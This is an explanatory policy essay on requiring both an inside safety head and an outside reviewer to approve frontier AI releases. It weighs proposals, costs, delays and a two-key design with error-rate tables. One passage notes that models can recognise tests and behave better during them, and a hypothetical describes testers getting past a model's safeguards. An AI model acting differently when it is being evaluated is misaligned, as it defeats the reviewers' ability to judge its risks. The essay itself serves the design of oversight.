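On 30 November, OpenAI called for developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the plan specifies neither the first limit nor the evidence needed to pass it. An agreement would also have to name who reviews that evidence and who can require a pause, since the plan assigns neither role.

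Sexton's proposal for Third Way comes closest to joint approval. An independent reviewer would have to find each frontier model safe before its developer could release it. The reviewer could be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, or a private auditor with a government licence.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require private auditors who find an imminent risk of catastrophe to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model, even during development. Sexton objects that nobody would have to decide before a release whether to block it. Developers would therefore not have to wait for approval before releasing a model.

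Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If members can leave when they dislike a decision, the body's role will be closer to giving advice than to holding a veto.

None of the legislation is certain to pass. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and may be more willing to act, but they could still face White House resistance (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

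### The case for an outside key

A chief executive can't dismiss an outside keyholder or cut their bonus. In the earlier model of shared pressure, the share of bad proposals that passed fell from 50.5% to 5.5% when an outsider replaced the second insider.

Sharing one reviewer among all developers could help further, for the same reason that single ethics review can stop more dangerous studies. Suppose five companies could each release the same dangerous model, and each company's inside keyholder would approve it 55% of the time, independently of the others. If every company had its own outside reviewer, who wrongly approved the model 10% of the time, at least one company would release it in about 25% of cases. If one reviewer with the same error rate made a single decision for all five, that would happen in about 10% of cases. Companies also couldn't shop around for a lenient reviewer. The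 shared reviewer's mistakes would affect every company, but this matters less if a single release is enough to cause the disaster.

Supporters also argue that a few weeks' delay costs little compared with a catastrophe. Suppose one release in 1,000 would be disastrous, and a month's review would catch a third of those. The review would then prevent one disaster in every 3,000 releases. If each month of delay cost society $100 million, the review would be worthwhile for disasters that cost more than $300 billion. The Covid-19 pandemic cost the world economy several trillion dollars, so a similar pandemic started with a model's help would easily exceed that threshold. But the argument depends heavily on the probability of disaster, which nobody knows well. If only one release in 100,000 were disastrous, the review would be worthwhile only for disasters that cost more than $30 trillion.

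There is some evidence that developers can bear delays of this length. Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, even though Amodei called that "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company that chooses when to wait probably loses less than one that has to wait for an official.

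The case is strongest for open weights, because a regulator that discovers a danger later can't order the company to switch the model off.

### The case against

Government reviewers may be far too slow. Sexton, who supports mandatory vetting, admits that developers release models every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years. Officials also have a reason to keep asking for more tests if the press will blame them for a disaster but not for a shelved model. A deadline for the review helps only if the rules specify what happens when it passes.

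Rivals who need nobody's approval could catch up or pull ahead. CGTN (2026), citing Politico and other media, reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the president to warn that the June order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. How far a country would fall behind depends on which stage of development the review delays. A developer can train its next model while a reviewer examines the current one, so a one-month review before each release would mean the public gets each model about a month later, but that delay would not grow from year to year.

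Amodei's proposed wait would recur with every generation of models. With two generations a year, a 75-day wait could cause up to five months of delay a year, although researchers could keep using older models in the meantime. A six-month lead over foreign rivals could then disappear in little more than a year. Critics who worry about China therefore have a stronger case against waits during development than against a short release review.

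An outside keyholder may also serve someone other than the public. Private auditors paid by the developers could approve models without proper scrutiny, much as auditors in Gujarat underreported pollution at the plants that hired them. An official could favour the president's friends, and large companies could lobby for tests that smaller competitors can't afford. The Fable 5 directive adds to the worry about political influence because Anthropic had already fallen out with the Department of War. But the government issued the directive without a vetting law. A law with published criteria and an independent reviewer might restrain such decisions, provided it also limited the government's other ways of blocking a model.

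Few people have the skills to do this work. CAISI's budget is $15 million a year, and Sexton wants at least $100 million. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will take 24 months of staff time. If each of 40 releases a year took that much work, the reviews would require 80 full-time experts, and a four-month review would last longer than many of the gaps between releases. Reviewing only the ten most significant releases would require 20 experts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* instead assessed whole companies and was meant to be repeated periodically rather than before each release. That suits frequent releases much better, but a dangerous model could come out between two assessments.

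Delay can also leave people exposed to attack. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps hospitals and power companies fix them, and criminals may already have a similar tool. Sexton would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. This keeps much of the benefit, though each additional user could leak or misuse that access.

### Dangers that a release review would miss

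Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model come too late to prevent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. An outside approval that covered only the release would have the same problem. Risk also depends on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which a test of the model alone can't measure.

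Outside keyholders may also add little if they rely on the company's tests, since a flaw in those tests can mislead both keyholders. For example, models can sometimes recognise a test and may behave better during it. Transluce's assignment, to check whether OpenAI's tests detect deception at all, may therefore be more useful than repeating those tests. Records of how a model behaved during months of ordinary work inside the company would be valuable too, because nobody designed that work as a test.

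### A design with two keys

Most parts of the following rule come from existing proposals and practices in other fields, though nobody has proposed this exact rule. It applies only to models markedly more capable than any already approved. Both keyholders must approve such a model before the company's staff can use it widely, and again before the public can use it.

| | Inside keyholder | Outside keyholder |
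|---|---|---|
| Who holds the key | The head of safety, whom only the board can remove | A reviewer at a public agency, with a fixed term and funding from a levy on all developers |
| What they judge | Whether the benefits justify the risks | Whether the model could cause a catastrophe despite its safeguards |
| What they see | The company's safety case and its employees' criticism of it | The same papers, an unredacted report from embedded evaluators, and results of tests the company has not seen |
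| Deadline | None, because the company applies only after the head of safety approves | 10 days for internal use, 30 days for release |
| If they don't answer | The company can't apply | Internal use may begin without new powers, such as open internet access; a model on the company's own computers may go to vetted defenders; weights stay unpublished |

The chief executive can't override either keyholder. If the outside reviewer refuses, the company can appeal to a panel of three experts, who must decide by majority within 14 days and publish their reasons. No minister or president may approve a model that the reviewer and the panel have refused, just as US university officials may not approve a study that an ethics board refused. Once a model is in use, either keyholder can halt it for 14 days, and only the panel can extend the halt.

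Suppose a developer builds a model that is very good at breaking into computers. The head of safety approves its release, and the company applies to the outside reviewer. On day 12, the reviewer's testers get past the safeguards with a method the company hadn't tried. The reviewer refuses a general release but lets a group of hospitals and power companies use the model to find their own weaknesses. The company repairs the safeguards and applies again on day 25. The testers fail to get past them, and the public gets the model on day 40. If the company had wanted to publish the weights, the reviewer would probably have refused again, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

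The default for a late answer matters a good deal. Suppose each keyholder wrongly approves 20% of dangerous models and wrongly refuses 10% of good ones, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, and the outside reviewer answers 80% of applications in time:

| Rule | Dangerous models approved | Good models refused |
|---|---|---|
| Inside key only | 20% | 10% |
| Both keys, if every answer came in time | 8.8% | 16.3% |
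| Both keys, silence counts as approval | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Both keys, silence counts as refusal | 7.0% | 33.0% |

Treating a reviewer's silence as refusal rather than approval stops an additional 4 of every 100 dangerous models but blocks an additional 18 of every 100 good ones. That may be justified when a company wants to publish the weights. For a model that the company can switch off, giving access to vetted defenders is a reasonable compromise. Hiring enough reviewers would be better than either default.

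### How supporters and critics would change it

Amodei would presumably add a check on training, since his plan would let the government block a risky run. Apollo would also want its evaluators involved during training, long before the company applied for approval. Checks at that stage would address dangers like the Hugging Face attack, but a training run changes from day to day, so a power to halt it on agreed warning signs seems more practical than repeated approvals. Sexton would probably want the public to see more of the evidence, and might object to releasing any model because a reviewer was late. A critic like Gyges would bar reviewers with friends or partners at the company, which would worsen the shortage of experts.

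Opponents such as Sacks would remove the requirement for outside approval and leave testing voluntary. A less drastic change would require approval only for open-weight models and models that fail a published test, and let companies release everything else after notifying the reviewer. That would avoid most of the delay, but it would miss any danger that the published test didn't cover. Companies that fear political interference might accept outside approval if it came from a licensed private auditor, as long as a public agency assigned the auditors and paid their fees.

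No version of the rule would bind a developer abroad that publishes its weights for anyone to download. Amodei wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other, but neither needs the other's agreement before a release.
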